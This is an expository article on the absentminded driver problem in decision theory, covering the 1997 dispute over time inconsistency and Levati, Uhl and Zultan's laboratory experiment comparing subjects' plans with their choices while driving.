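# Levati, Uhl and Zultan's laboratory test of the absentminded driver

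## The absentminded driver and the dispute of 1997

The absentminded driver is a decision problem about a man who has to leave a highway at the second of two exits but cannot tell the exits apart. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) as a case in which a person's best plan can look wrong to him when he has to carry it out, although he has learned nothing new and wants the same things as before. Game theorists soon disagreed over whether the example contains a real inconsistency or only a faulty analysis. Most of the argument concerns what a rational driver ought to do, but Levati, Uhl and Zultan tested what people actually do in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2014). They had students in Jena, Germany, make the same choices first as plans and then during the simulated drive, when they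 exited more often. How much this result matters depends on two rival analyses from 1997.

### The plan

The absentminded driver is in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and has to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. When he reaches an intersection, he cannot tell which of the two it is or remember whether he has already passed one. He knows this about himself, and he has no notes or other aids for keeping count.

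An information set is a group of decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. The driver's two intersections form one information set, so his strategy must prescribe the same thing at both. He has imperfect recall, which means that he forgets something he knew or did earlier. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and game theorists afterwards mostly studied games with perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein called the driver's particular problem absentmindedness, meaning that he can face the same decision twice without knowing whether he has faced it before. This doesn't require a bad memory, since a driver may clearly remember every intersection and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

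Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. If his rule is to exit, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, and if it is to continue, he ends up at the motel and gets 1. To get home, he would have to act differently at the two intersections, which neither rule allows, so at the planning stage (before the journey) he chooses to continue.

At the action stage, he reaches an intersection. His plan takes him through both intersections, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now would bring 0 if this is the first and 4 if it is the second, an average of 2, while following the plan would bring only 1, so he wants to exit. Yet he was certain all along that he would reach an intersection, and his preferences have not changed. In ordinary examples of time inconsistency, a person's tastes or information change along the way, but here the inconsistency comes from a conflict between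 two respectable principles. The first is to keep to an optimal plan unless there is news, and the second is to maximise his expected payoff, given his beliefs, whenever he acts. The second principle does not settle his choice either, because if he concludes that he would have exited at the first intersection too, then this must be the first, and he ought to continue.

The driver can sometimes get home if he randomises separately at each intersection. In a behavioral strategy, he continues with the same probability at each intersection but makes an independent draw each time, so he may continue at the first and exit at the second. If he tosses a fair coin each time, he gets home on a quarter of his journeys and to the motel on another quarter, for an average payoff of 1.25. A mixed strategy is a single random draw before the journey that fixes the same action for both intersections, so it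 can only average the payoffs of 0 and 1. John Isbell showed in 1957 that a behavioral strategy can beat every fixed rule only where there is absentmindedness.

Let p be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection. He gets home with probability p(1−p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is 4p(1−p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero, so the best value of p at the planning stage, written p*, is 2/3. It gives him an average payoff of 4/3.

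### Second thoughts at an intersection

Randomising does not remove the conflict. A driver who follows the plan of 2/3 and arrives at an intersection has to form a belief about where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein derive this belief from long-run frequencies. Over many journeys, he reaches the first intersection every time and the second two times out of three. Three of every five intersections he reaches are therefore first ones, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. They also consider a rule that divides the probability of each whole journey equally among its intersections, which gives a probability of 2/3 instead. They hold no firm view on which rule is right, and the conflict arises under both.

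Now let him reconsider, on the assumption that whatever probability he picks will apply both here and at any later intersection. Write α for his belief that he is at the first. His expected payoff is then

α[4p(1−p) + p²] + (1−α)[4(1−p) + p].

The first bracket is the value of a journey with both choices ahead, and the second is the value when only the last choice remains. The best p is (7α − 3)/6α, or zero if that is negative. With α = 1 the formula gives 2/3, so the driver keeps to the plan if he is sure he is at the first intersection. With α = 3/5 it gives 1/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2008) calculates in *The Absentminded Driver* that switching to 1/3 seems to be worth 9/5, against 8/5 for keeping to the plan.

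The driver would want to change the new probability too. If he regularly continued with probability 1/3, he would seldom reach the second intersection, so he would believe with probability 3/4 that he was at the first. The same formula would then give a probability of 1/2. In general, a driver who has been continuing with probability p wants to switch to 2/3 − p/2, which equals p only when p is 4/9. Continuing with probability 4/9, and so exiting with probability 5/9, is therefore the only strategy he would not want to change when he reached an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein call this strategy time consistent, although it is not optimal.

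Schwarz points to a weakness in the step from 2/3 to 1/3. The calculation varies p but holds the belief at 3/5, although how often the driver reaches the second intersection depends on p. If the belief changes with p, the best choice is about 0.53, which is closer to the planned 2/3 but still below it.

A driver who actually acted on any of these second thoughts would do worse than one who kept to his plan:

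| Probability of continuing | How the driver arrives at it | Average payoff if he uses it at both intersections |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Best plan before the journey | 1.33 |
| about 0.53 | Re-optimising, with a belief that moves with the choice | 1.28 |
| 4/9 | The strategy that survives its own re-examination | 1.19 |
| 1/3 | Re-optimising once, starting from the plan | 1.00 |

A driver who switches to 1/3 at every intersection earns no more than he would by driving straight to the motel. Piccione and Rubinstein do not recommend switching. They write that committing oneself to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but argue that ordinary expected-utility reasoning, applied at the intersection, seems to lead away from that plan.

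### Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, find no paradox in the example. They call it "provocative and worth having" but consider the analysis questionable. They place two requirements on how the driver may reason at an intersection. First, he decides only what he does there, because he has already made the choice at the other intersection or will make it when he arrives. Second, he knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other".

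The first requirement splits the single p into two numbers, one for the choice he is making now and one for the choice he expects of himself at the other intersection. Fix the second at the planned 2/3, so that he again believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he exits now, he gets 0 in the first case and 4 in the second:

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

If he continues now and is at the first intersection, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and miss it with probability 2/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he is already at the second, continuing takes him to the motel for 1:

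3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Both actions are worth the same, and so is every way of randomising between them. He cannot gain by leaving the plan.

The second requirement rules out every probability of continuing except 2/3, the only one at which the driver can act at this intersection as he expects to act at the other. If he expects to continue at the other with a probability above 2/3, he does strictly better by exiting at this one. The same reasoning would make him exit at the other, so his expectation was wrong. If he expects a probability below 2/3, he does strictly better by continuing, and his expectation is wrong again.

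This also explains the apparent gain from switching to 1/3. Switching lowers the driver's expected payoff by 1/3 if he is at the first intersection and raises it by 1 if he is at the second. With beliefs of 3/5 and 2/5, the net gain is 1/5. But the belief of 2/5 assumes that he went through the first intersection using the old rule, and a driver convinced by the argument for switching would have been just as convinced there.

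The same plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at an intersection. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short companion note by Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), explains this difference with a passenger who has no control over the car. The car exits with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and for $30 he can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car stays on the highway to the end. Before the start, his chance of winning is 1/4, so the ticket loses $5 on average. At an intersection, he puts the chance at 1/3, so the ticket gains $3.33 on average. He has received no news, but he may now be at the second intersection, where the ticket is a good buy, whereas at the start his chance is the same as at the first intersection. The value of a bet to him can therefore change without any change in what he ought to do. Aumann, Hart and Perry advise the driver that "one should do what one planned to do".

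Schwarz is not satisfied with this solution. If the driver knows that he will use 2/3 at the other intersection, every choice at this one is worth 8/5, so the calculation gives him no reason to pick 2/3 over any other probability. He can see that the same holds at the other intersection, so it is hard to say how he could be sure of using 2/3 there. This objection is consistent with the claim that the plan cannot be improved, but it counts against the stronger claim that a driver at an intersection has a fresh reason to prefer the plan. A driver with no random device should exit here if he expects to continue at the other intersection, and continue here if he expects to exit there, so no fixed rule meets both requirements.

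### The common ground and the quarrel

The equality of 8/5 and 8/5 was not new. It stands in the very paper that Aumann and his colleagues were criticising, in a section that discussions with Aumann himself and with Roger Myerson had helped to shape. There Piccione and Rubinstein treat the driver as two selves, one for each intersection, each of whom takes the other's behavior as given. They call this the "modified multiself" approach, and their Proposition 3 proves that every optimal behavioral strategy passes its test, in the driver's problem and in any other decision problem of this type. (Page 19 of the article gives the driver's optimal strategy as "exit with probability 2/3", a misprint for continue.)

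The two sides agree on the theorem and the best plan but disagree about what a driver may assume at an intersection. He could assume that his action at the other intersection is fixed, whatever he does now, or that he will follow the same rule there as he adopts here. The first assumption supports 2/3 and the second leads to 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein find both assumptions somewhat intuitive but consider neither "to be universally valid".

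Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) kept to this position in a rejoinder, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox: Synthesis and Responses*, which appeared in the same volume as the replies. Several other contributors had also arrived at 2/3, among them Itzhak Gilboa, who recast the driver as two agents with no control over each other. Piccione and Rubinstein were unimpressed by the agreement, because the contributors had reached the number from quite different assumptions. They grant that the two requirements are possible and even plausible, but see nothing that makes them compulsory. Their critics had written of a "mysterious psychic process" by which a driver would control an intersection where he is not. In reply, they ask what process persuades a driver that changing his action now is a single event, and no evidence of what he will do when identical circumstances come up again. They also refuse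 to set aside the version without randomising, which their critics had thought not particularly interesting. They think the paradox is strongest in that version, and that it is not obvious that a rational person always has a random device to hand.

The rejoinder adds a version of the problem in which a computer program works out the rational strategy at each intersection. The driver can then type Y to carry out the result, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability from then on. If the program has produced 2/3, and the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, then for some stated probabilities he expects to gain by typing N. The only result he never expects to gain by replacing is 4/9. (The rejoinder misprints this too, giving 5/9 as the probability of continuing.) Typing N fixes his action at the later intersection as well as at this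 one, which is the power that Aumann and his colleagues deny him. The variant therefore shows that the answer depends on what the driver controls, but not that he controls more than his present choice in the original problem. Piccione and Rubinstein concede that 4/9 would fail other tests, and they say they are still confused about how the paradox resolves.

The two ways of reasoning lead to different choices, although neither side was forecasting behavior. A driver who reconsiders as though his present choice governed both intersections will exit more often at the action stage than he planned. With the original payoffs, his probability of continuing falls from 2/3 to 0.53, 4/9 or 1/3, depending on how he handles his beliefs. A driver who treats his choice at the other intersection as fixed, and expects it to follow his plan, gains nothing by changing, so his probability of continuing should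 be the same at the planning and action stages. Levati and colleagues hypothesized that people would exit more often at the action stage, as the first way of reasoning implies.

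## Earlier experiments and the design used in Jena

To test this hypothesis, an experimenter needs absentminded subjects. Huck and Müller (2000), the first economists to study the driver in a laboratory, argued in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* that the standard methods of experimental economics can neither induce absentmindedness nor control for it. Deck and Sarangi (2006) recount in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* that Huck and Müller thought narcotics might work but were unwilling to use them.

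### Two players in place of one driver

Huck and Müller instead tested Gilboa's version of the problem, in which two players share the role of the driver and receive the same payoff. One decides at the first exit and the other at the second, but neither knows which exit is his. Each player is therefore as uncertain as the driver about where he is, even though neither has forgotten anything.

When players kept changing partners at random, Huck and Müller found strong support for the equilibrium in which everyone continues with the probability that is best at the planning stage. When players stayed with the same partner, one learned to continue and the other to exit. With the original payoffs, such a pair gets home whenever the player who continues is at the first exit. This happens half the time, so the pair earns 2 on average, compared with 4/3 under a single driver's best plan.

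The result with changing partners agrees with Aumann and colleagues' advice, but it is weak evidence about a single driver. Two separate people cannot control each other's choices, so the experiment builds in an assumption that Piccione and Rubinstein consider optional. Huck and Müller, who published their study in the *International Game Theory Review* in 2002, also did not ask anyone for a plan. Deck and Sarangi add that a player who exits gambles with his partner's money as well as his own, and that people may exit less because they like to leave a partner something to decide.

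### Five-second decisions

Deck and Sarangi, two American economists, tried to make individual subjects forget by dividing their attention, a technique from psychology that relies on people remembering less when they attend to two things at once. Their subjects were undergraduates at the University of Arkansas, who made their choices on handheld computers in noisy places such as the student union.

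In each of 30 five-second periods, the subject saw a map of a highway with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay. In the same five seconds, he also had to match a letter, which earned him ten cents. Each map appeared twice, but never in consecutive periods. His first choice on a map applied to the first exit and his second choice to the second exit. He had to make the second choice even if he had already exited.

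Subjects then took a memory test with 16 maps, half of them new, and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. All figures here come from the 2006 working paper. The 54 subjects averaged 7.53 correct answers out of the 14 that Deck and Sarangi counted, where guessing would have given 7. The average was significantly above 7, but the distribution of scores did not differ significantly from guessing. Subjects seem to have remembered only a little. They recognised 63% of the maps they had seen, but also claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

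One map had payoffs of 1 at the first exit, 5 at the second and 2 at the end of the road. This is the original problem with 1 added to every payoff, so the best plan is still to continue with probability 2/3, and only a third of subjects should take the first exit. Of the 51 who answered both times, 65% took it, 14% took the second exit, and 22% drove to the end. Subjects chose to exit about as often the second time they saw the map as the first, as one would expect if they could not tell the two times apart.

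Deck and Sarangi asked for plans only after subjects had driven themselves. They told subjects to imagine a futuristic car that drives itself but cannot keep track of the exits, so they had to program it either always to exit or always to stay. With (1, 5, 2), 54% programmed the car to stay although they had ended up at the first exit when they drove themselves. Only 24% programmed the destination they had reached themselves. The first 11 subjects planned for a different map by accident, so at most 43 planned for this one. In the published version, *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009), Deck and Sarangi describe the behavior as consistent with many subjects "falling prey to the temporal paradox".

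Levati and colleagues found a flaw in this comparison. On the road, subjects chose twice and could use a behavioral strategy. The programmed car allowed only one action for both exits, so subjects could plan only a mixed strategy. With (1, 5, 2), the best mixed strategy is to continue for certain, which pays 2. The best behavioral strategy is to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection, which pays 2 1/3 on average. A subject who used the same 2/3 in a single draw for both exits would earn only 1 2/3 on average.

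A consistent subject would therefore program the car to stay, yet take the first exit a third of the time when he drove himself. Deck and Sarangi would count each of those exits as an instance of the paradox. Their figure of 54% is higher than a third, so the flaw may not explain the whole result. But they measure the excess against a theoretical best strategy, and people may exit too often for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Levati and colleagues suggest, for example, that a picture of an exit on the right may lead people to exit. Such a bias would affect plans too, so the way to check is to collect plans and actions of the same kind from the same people.

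### Planning with an urn

In Jena, subjects could use behavioral strategies at both stages. They imagined an urn of 100 balls, each marked "exit" or "continue", and decided how many of each kind it should contain. A subject who wanted to continue with probability of about 2/3 would choose 67 "continue" balls and 33 "exit" balls. The computer drew one ball for the first intersection. If it was marked "continue", the computer put the ball back and drew again from the same urn for the second intersection, so the two draws were independent. Huck and Müller had used a similar device.

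Subjects first had 15 minutes to practise. They could enter any three payoffs, fill the urn and see the probability of each outcome and the average payoff. A "travel" button then simulated single journeys. Subjects could discover by trial and error that randomising sometimes beats both fixed rules.

Then, at the planning stage, each subject filled an urn for each of 56 maps. There were 14 sets of payoffs, and each appeared on four backgrounds: yellow, green, blue and purple.

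### Driving the same maps

Subjects received the instructions for the action stage only after they finished planning. They again filled an urn for each map, but now every map appeared twice, with other maps in between. The draw at the first intersection came from the urn they filled when the map first appeared, and the draw at the second came from the urn they filled when it appeared again. As in Deck and Sarangi's experiment, subjects made the second choice even if the first draw had been "exit".

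This last rule changes the driver's problem slightly. He now makes exactly two choices on every map, but the second has no effect if he has already exited. Any choice is therefore equally likely to be his first or his second, whatever his strategy. If he continues with probability 2/3, he is at the first intersection with probability 1/2, at a second intersection that he has reached with probability 1/3, and making a choice that has no effect with probability 1/6. Three in five of the choices that have an effect are at the first intersection, as in the original problem.

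The two theories also give the same advice as before. Write a, b and c for the payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. For the maps where randomising is worthwhile, the best probability of continuing at the planning stage is

p* = (b − a) / [2(b − c)].

A driver who reconsiders as though his choice governed both intersections will subtract from p* the probability that he is at a second intersection where his choice counts. With the original payoffs, this gives 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A driver who takes his other choice as fixed at 2/3 still finds exiting and continuing equally good. Each is now worth 4/3 to him instead of 8/5, because he has to allow for the chance that his choice is idle. (The general formula for this value in Levati and colleagues' article omits the payoff from idle choices. The slip matters only when the first exit pays something, and it does not affect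 the driver's indifference.)

Levati and colleagues imposed no time limit, because time pressure encourages intuitive answers and they wanted to know whether people would be inconsistent even when they had time to think. To make subjects forget, they relied on the number of maps and their similarity. Remembering a set of payoffs was not enough, because the same numbers came up eight times during the action stage, twice on each of four colors. Subjects had also seen all of these maps while planning, so a feeling of familiarity would not help them much either.

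Another 16 maps were fillers, which Levati and colleagues left out of the analysis. Fillers took up the first ten periods because a subject could be sure then that he was seeing a map for the first time, and because people tend to remember the first items in a series better than later ones. Including the fillers, each subject saw 72 maps and made 144 choices, without knowing in advance how many there would be.

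### Induced and imposed absentmindedness

Showing subjects the maps in this way relied on induced absentmindedness, so the test worked only if they forgot the maps they had seen. But even a subject who forgot every map could use the time elapsed in the session as a clue. A map near the start was probably new and one near the end probably was not, so he could earn more by continuing often at first and exiting more later. That would be a sensible response to information about where he was, not a time inconsistency.

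The other half of the subjects had imposed absentmindedness. After a subject had made both choices for a map, the computer applied them to the two intersections in either the original or the reverse order, with equal probability. Even a subject who had a perfect memory or kept careful track of time could not know which intersection his current choice would apply to.

Levati and colleagues kept the long series of maps in this version too, to make it hard for subjects to recognise a map's second appearance and remember their first choice. If they had asked for the two choices one after the other, a subject could have continued in one and exited in the other, even with this random order, as Huck and Müller's fixed pairs learned to do. On every paradox tree in the experiment, this pays more on average than the best behavioral strategy.

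The random order makes the game harder to interpret. A driver who reconsiders as though his choice governed both intersections may want to exit much more often or only slightly more often, depending on how he understands the procedure, and with some mistaken beliefs he would not want to exit more often at all. But the best plan is the same under every interpretation, and a driver who takes his other choice as fixed is always predicted to have no reason to depart from that plan.

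Levati and colleagues also divided the subjects in another way. In half the sessions, subjects had to guess in every period whether they were at the first or second intersection, and then choose one of three bets on their guess:

| Bet | Gain if the guess is right | Loss if it is wrong | Highest average return when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | below 2/3 |
| B | 3 | 5 | between 2/3 and 5/6 |
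| C | 5 | 15 | above 5/6 |

A subject with no idea where he is breaks even on average with bet A, loses 1 with bet B and loses 5 with bet C, so he should choose A unless he enjoys risk. A cautious subject might choose A even if he remembered something, so the bets alone cannot show that a person has forgotten. The imposed version provides a comparison, because subjects there can do no better than if they were guessing a coin toss. If subjects with induced absentmindedness remembered more, they should bet more boldly than subjects in the imposed version.

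Asking people in every period to guess where they are might change how they drive, so half of the sessions included no guesses or bets. This gave four treatments, with absentmindedness either induced or imposed, and with or without guesses. Every subject took part in the planning stage and in one of the four versions of the action stage.

### Payoffs and procedure

Ten of the 14 payoff sets were paradox trees, which have their highest payoff at the second exit. For these, Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts more exiting at the action stage. The other four were controls, with the highest payoff at the first exit or at the end of the road. A subject should always exit in the first case and always continue in the second, both when planning and when driving, so choices on the controls show whether the subject understood the task. Payoffs were in experimental currency, with 10 units worth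 €0.07.

| Tree | First exit | Second exit | End of the road | Best probability of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 30 | 90 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 20 | 80 | 10 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 30 | 50 | 10 | 0.25 |
| 11 (control) | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
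| 12 (control) | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 13 (control) | 20 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| 14 (control) | 10 | 30 | 60 | 1 |

Tree 3 is the original problem with its payoffs multiplied by ten. Deck and Sarangi used the word "paradox" more narrowly, for maps on which the end of the road also pays more than the first exit. This is true only of trees 1 to 5. On trees 7 to 10, unlike in the story of the man in the bar, a driver who could not randomise would do best to exit. The best plan on these trees still involves randomising, and the two theories differ on them in the same way.

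Levati and colleagues ran the experiment in April and December 2009 at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena and issued a working paper in June 2010. The subjects were 144 undergraduates from the city's Friedrich Schiller University. Each treatment had 36 subjects, split between two sessions of 18, for eight sessions in all. Subjects sat at screened-off computers and answered questions on the rules before they began. Each session lasted about two hours.

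Subjects did not learn the draws or their earnings until the end, so the results of earlier journeys could not affect their later choices. However, everyone planned first and drove afterwards, so tiredness or boredom could also have produced differences between the two stages. The control trees give some indication of how much careless behavior increased.

Each subject received the sum of his payoffs from both stages, on average €35.40, including €2.50 for turning up. Levati and colleagues spread the money over many small payments so that subjects would have little reason to avoid risk. The drawback is that a single mistake cost very little. On tree 3, a subject who continued with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3 at both intersections would lose just over two cents on average.

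## What the subjects chose

Mistakes cost subjects very little, so Levati and colleagues first checked whether subjects had understood the task and taken it seriously. They next checked whether subjects had really forgotten the maps, and then compared the subjects' plans with their actions.

### The control trees

At the planning stage, subjects gave exactly the right answer, always exiting on trees 11 and 12 and always continuing on trees 13 and 14, in more than 90% of their choices on each tree. They did it less often at the action stage, but on three of the four trees their average choice hardly moved:

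| Control tree (payoffs) | Exactly right, planning | Exactly right, action | Average probability of continuing, planning | Average probability of continuing, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (50, 10, 30) | 92% | 56% | 2% | 23% |
| 12 (60, 40, 20) | 94% | 78% | 2% | 7% |
| 13 (20, 10, 50) | 92% | 84% | 97% | 95% |
| 14 (10, 30, 60) | 93% | 88% | 98% | 96% |

The small changes on trees 12 to 14 suggest that subjects became slightly more careless as the session went on. Tree 11 differs from these three control trees, where the same action is best at both intersections. On tree 11, always exiting is the best plan, but a driver who knew he was at the second intersection would continue, because the end of the road pays 30 and the second exit only 10. Levati and colleagues conjecture that subjects were sometimes swayed by the possibility that they were already at the second intersection.

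The paradox trees have no obvious answer, and Levati and colleagues did not expect anyone to work out p* exactly. They looked at whether subjects continued more often on the trees where p* is higher. Subjects did, and the correlation between p* and the average choice across the ten trees was 0.906.

Despite the high correlation, subjects' average plans differed from the best probabilities. On tree 10, where the best probability of continuing is 25%, the average plan in the four treatments was between 37% and 45%. On tree 1, where the best is 75%, it was between 61% and 64%. At the action stage, subjects continued on tree 10 with an average probability of 28% to 31%, which is still above the best plan. Anyone who measured inconsistency by comparing these actions with the theoretical optimum, as Deck and Sarangi did, would conclude that subjects exited too rarely, although they exited more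 often than they had planned.

### How much subjects remembered

Under induced absentmindedness, a subject who recognised a map would know that he was choosing for the second intersection. On a paradox tree he should exit for certain, since the second exit pays the most. If many subjects recognised maps, their average probability of continuing should be lower the second time a map appeared.

Subjects were slightly less likely to continue on a map's second appearance than on its first. Levati and colleagues estimated the difference with regressions that control for p*. The probability of continuing was 6.9 percentage points lower on the second appearance among subjects who had to guess where they were, and 3.2 points lower among those who did not.

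Some of this difference may come from subjects using the time elapsed as a clue, not from recognising maps. When the regressions also control for the period, the difference falls to 2.5 points with guesses and 2.0 points without, and the second figure is significant only at the 10% level. For subjects who guessed, controlling for both the guess and the period leaves a difference of 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Levati and colleagues acknowledge that this last test is imperfect, because a subject who remembered a map would also guess "second", so controlling for his guess removes the effect of real memory as well as that of hunches.

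Levati, Uhl and Zultan put real recall at about 2–3%. This probably understates the share of maps that subjects recognised, because it treats a difference in the average choice as a share of maps. Subjects continued with an average probability of roughly 40%, and a subject who recognised a map should have cut this to zero. A difference of 2 to 2.5 points would then mean that subjects recognised about 5–7% of the maps when they came up again. But even this would lower the average of all action-stage choices by only about one point.

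The bets also suggest that subjects under induced absentmindedness did not often know where they were. They chose the safest bet 85.2% of the time, the middle bet 9.7% and the riskiest 5.1%. Under imposed absentmindedness, where memory could not help, the figures were 80.7%, 18.4% and 1.0%. If the induced group had often known where they were, they should have bet more boldly overall than the imposed group, but they did not. They did choose the riskiest bet more often, which fits with subjects occasionally recognising a map. However, the two conditions used different groups of 36 people, so some of the difference may come from how much each group liked risk.

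Under imposed absentmindedness, the average probability of continuing ranged from 30% to 76% across the trees, depending on the payoffs. Subjects therefore also cannot have often paired a choice to continue with a choice to exit, since that would have pulled the average towards 50% on every tree.

### Plans against actions

Levati and colleagues could compare plans and actions 40 times, once for each of the ten paradox trees in each of the four treatments. The average probability of continuing was lower at the action stage in all 40 comparisons. Three of the trees illustrate the pattern in the two treatments without guesses:

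| Tree | p* | Induced: plan | Induced: action | Imposed: plan | Imposed: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 63.7% | 49.7% | 63.9% | 58.4% |
| 5 | 60% | 60.5% | 43.5% | 61.0% | 51.0% |
| 10 | 25% | 45.1% | 30.8% | 40.9% | 30.0% |

Over all ten trees, action-stage continuing averaged 69.0% of its planned level under induced absentmindedness and 85.1% under imposed absentmindedness.

For each comparison, Levati and colleagues averaged a subject's choices over the four colors and tested whether the 36 subjects in the treatment had shifted in one direction. All 20 differences under induced absentmindedness were significant at any conventional level. Levati and colleagues count only three of the 40 as not significant, but this uses a 10% threshold. At the more usual 5% there are five, all under imposed absentmindedness:

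| Treatment | Tree | Plan | Action | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, with guesses | 2 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.278 |
| Imposed, with guesses | 4 | 60.7% | 59.1% | 0.391 |
| Imposed, without guesses | 1 | 63.9% | 58.4% | 0.085 |
| Imposed, without guesses | 3 | 80.0% | 76.2% | 0.221 |
| Imposed, without guesses | 4 | 63.8% | 58.0% | 0.066 |

The same 36 people made the choices on all ten trees in a treatment, so the 40 comparisons are not independent. A subject who generally exited more at the action stage would push all ten comparisons in the same direction. The stronger evidence is that the average fell in four separate groups of people.

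All five of the weak results are on trees 1 to 4, which have the highest values of p*. On tree 3, which has the payoffs of the original problem, the average probability of continuing under induced absentmindedness fell from 77% to 53% without guesses and from 78% to 44% with them. Under imposed absentmindedness, it fell by only four or five points. The two versions were much closer on trees with a low p*. On tree 10, without guesses, the drop was 14 points under induced absentmindedness and 11 under imposed.

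### What changed the size of the gap

Levati and colleagues also analysed the planning–action gap, which is a subject's probability of continuing in one action-stage choice minus his average planning-stage probability for the same payoffs. A negative gap means he exited more often than he had planned. Averaged over the ten trees, the gap under induced absentmindedness was about −16 points without guesses and −20 with them. Under imposed absentmindedness, it was about −9 without guesses and −6 with them.

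Levati and colleagues' regressions use all 11,520 action-stage choices on the paradox trees. Imposing absentmindedness instead of inducing it made the gap 10.6 points smaller (standard error 2.2). Asking for guesses had no clear effect on average (estimate 0.9 points, standard error 2.2). The gap was larger with guesses when absentmindedness was induced and smaller with guesses when it was imposed, but the evidence for this difference is weak, significant only at the 10% level. When they let the gap vary with p*, the predicted gap remained negative in all four treatments and over the whole range of trees.

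Some of the gap seems to have built up during the action stage. Under induced absentmindedness with guesses, the probability of continuing fell by an estimated 0.11 points per period, or about 15 points from the eleventh period, after the opening fillers, to the last. That decline could be reasonable, but under imposed absentmindedness the time gave subjects no clue. The probability of continuing still fell there, by an estimated 0.03 points per period with guesses and 0.09 without. The larger figure adds up to about 12 points over the same periods, more than the average gap in that treatment. It is somewhat uncertain, because the same table appears to contain a misprint in the figure for induced absentmindedness without guesses. If the 0.09 is right, subjects in the imposed version without guesses began the action stage fairly close to their plans and drifted away from them.

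The gap was also larger when subjects made riskier bets. Under induced absentmindedness, choices with the riskiest bet had a gap 20 points larger than those of subjects who did not bet, and choices with the middle bet had a gap 10 points larger. Real recall may explain this pattern, since a subject who recognised a map would both exit and bet heavily on "second". But it can explain only a small part of the overall result, because most choices came with the safest bet, and these still had an average gap of about −19 points.

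Under imposed absentmindedness, risky bets should have been unrelated to exiting. Yet the gap was about 13 points larger with the riskiest bet than with the safest. Subjects made the riskiest bet only 1% of the time in this treatment, so this estimate is based on few choices.

### Choices by stated guess

The guesses themselves were related to behavior much more broadly. Under induced absentmindedness, subjects continued far less often when they guessed they were at the second intersection. On tree 5, they continued with an average probability of 70% after guessing "first" and 26% after guessing "second". Some may have remembered the map, and others may have judged from the time that the map was probably a repeat. In either case, exiting more often after guessing "second" could have been sensible.

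Under imposed absentmindedness, subjects' guesses were no better than chance, but subjects still acted on them. On tree 5, they continued with an average probability of 56.2% after guessing "first" and 39.8% after guessing "second". The average was lower after "second" on all ten paradox trees, and the difference was significant at the 5% level on nine of them. The difference was small on the trees with the lowest p*, at less than two percentage points on trees 9 and 10.

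Subjects based their bets and their driving choices on the same guess about which intersection they were at, so hedging cannot explain this pattern. To reduce his risk, a subject could have chosen as if he were at one intersection and bet that he was at the other, gaining something either way.

On trees 1 to 5 under imposed absentmindedness, subjects who guessed "first" continued about as often as they had planned. On tree 5, for example, the average plan was to continue 56.7% of the time, and subjects continued 56.2% of the time after guessing "first". Almost all of the extra exiting on these trees therefore came after a guess of "second". On trees 6 to 10, subjects exited more than planned after either guess.

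The averages also roughly indicate how often subjects made each guess. On tree 5 under induced absentmindedness, the average over all choices was 40%, much closer to the 26% after "second" than to the 70% after "first". Subjects therefore seem to have guessed "second" well over half the time, although exactly half of their choices were for the second intersection. Under imposed absentmindedness, the overall average of 51% was closer to the figure for "first", which suggests that subjects guessed "first" more often. These are only inferences, and the article's breakdown of guesses under induced absentmindedness lists "first" as the more common guess. But that breakdown is also inconsistent with the article's overall figures for the bets, so it may contain an error.

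## How the choices compare with the two theories

The average probability of continuing fell in all 40 comparisons, as Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis predicts. Levati and colleagues tested only the direction of this change, but the analysis also gives a figure for each tree. Readers can use the article's formulas and averages to check the size of the change.

### Predictions for any payoffs

Write a, b and c again for the payoffs at the first exit, the second exit and the end of the road. A driver who continues with probability p at both intersections earns on average

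(1−p)a + p(1−p)b + p²c = a + (b−a)p − (b−c)p².

Setting the slope, (b−a) − 2(b−c)p, to zero gives the earlier formula for the best plan:

p* = (b−a) / [2(b−c)].

At the action stage in Jena, half of a subject's choices are for the first intersection. Write s for the probability, in his view, that he is at a second intersection where his choice still counts. The remaining probability, ½ − s, is that he has already exited and his choice is idle. If he reasons as though his present choice governs both intersections, he expects

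½[a + (b−a)p − (b−c)p²] + s[b − (b−c)p] + (½−s)a.

This is highest at p* − s, or at zero if s is larger than p*. The driver therefore wants to exit more often than he planned whenever he thinks his choice might count at the second intersection.

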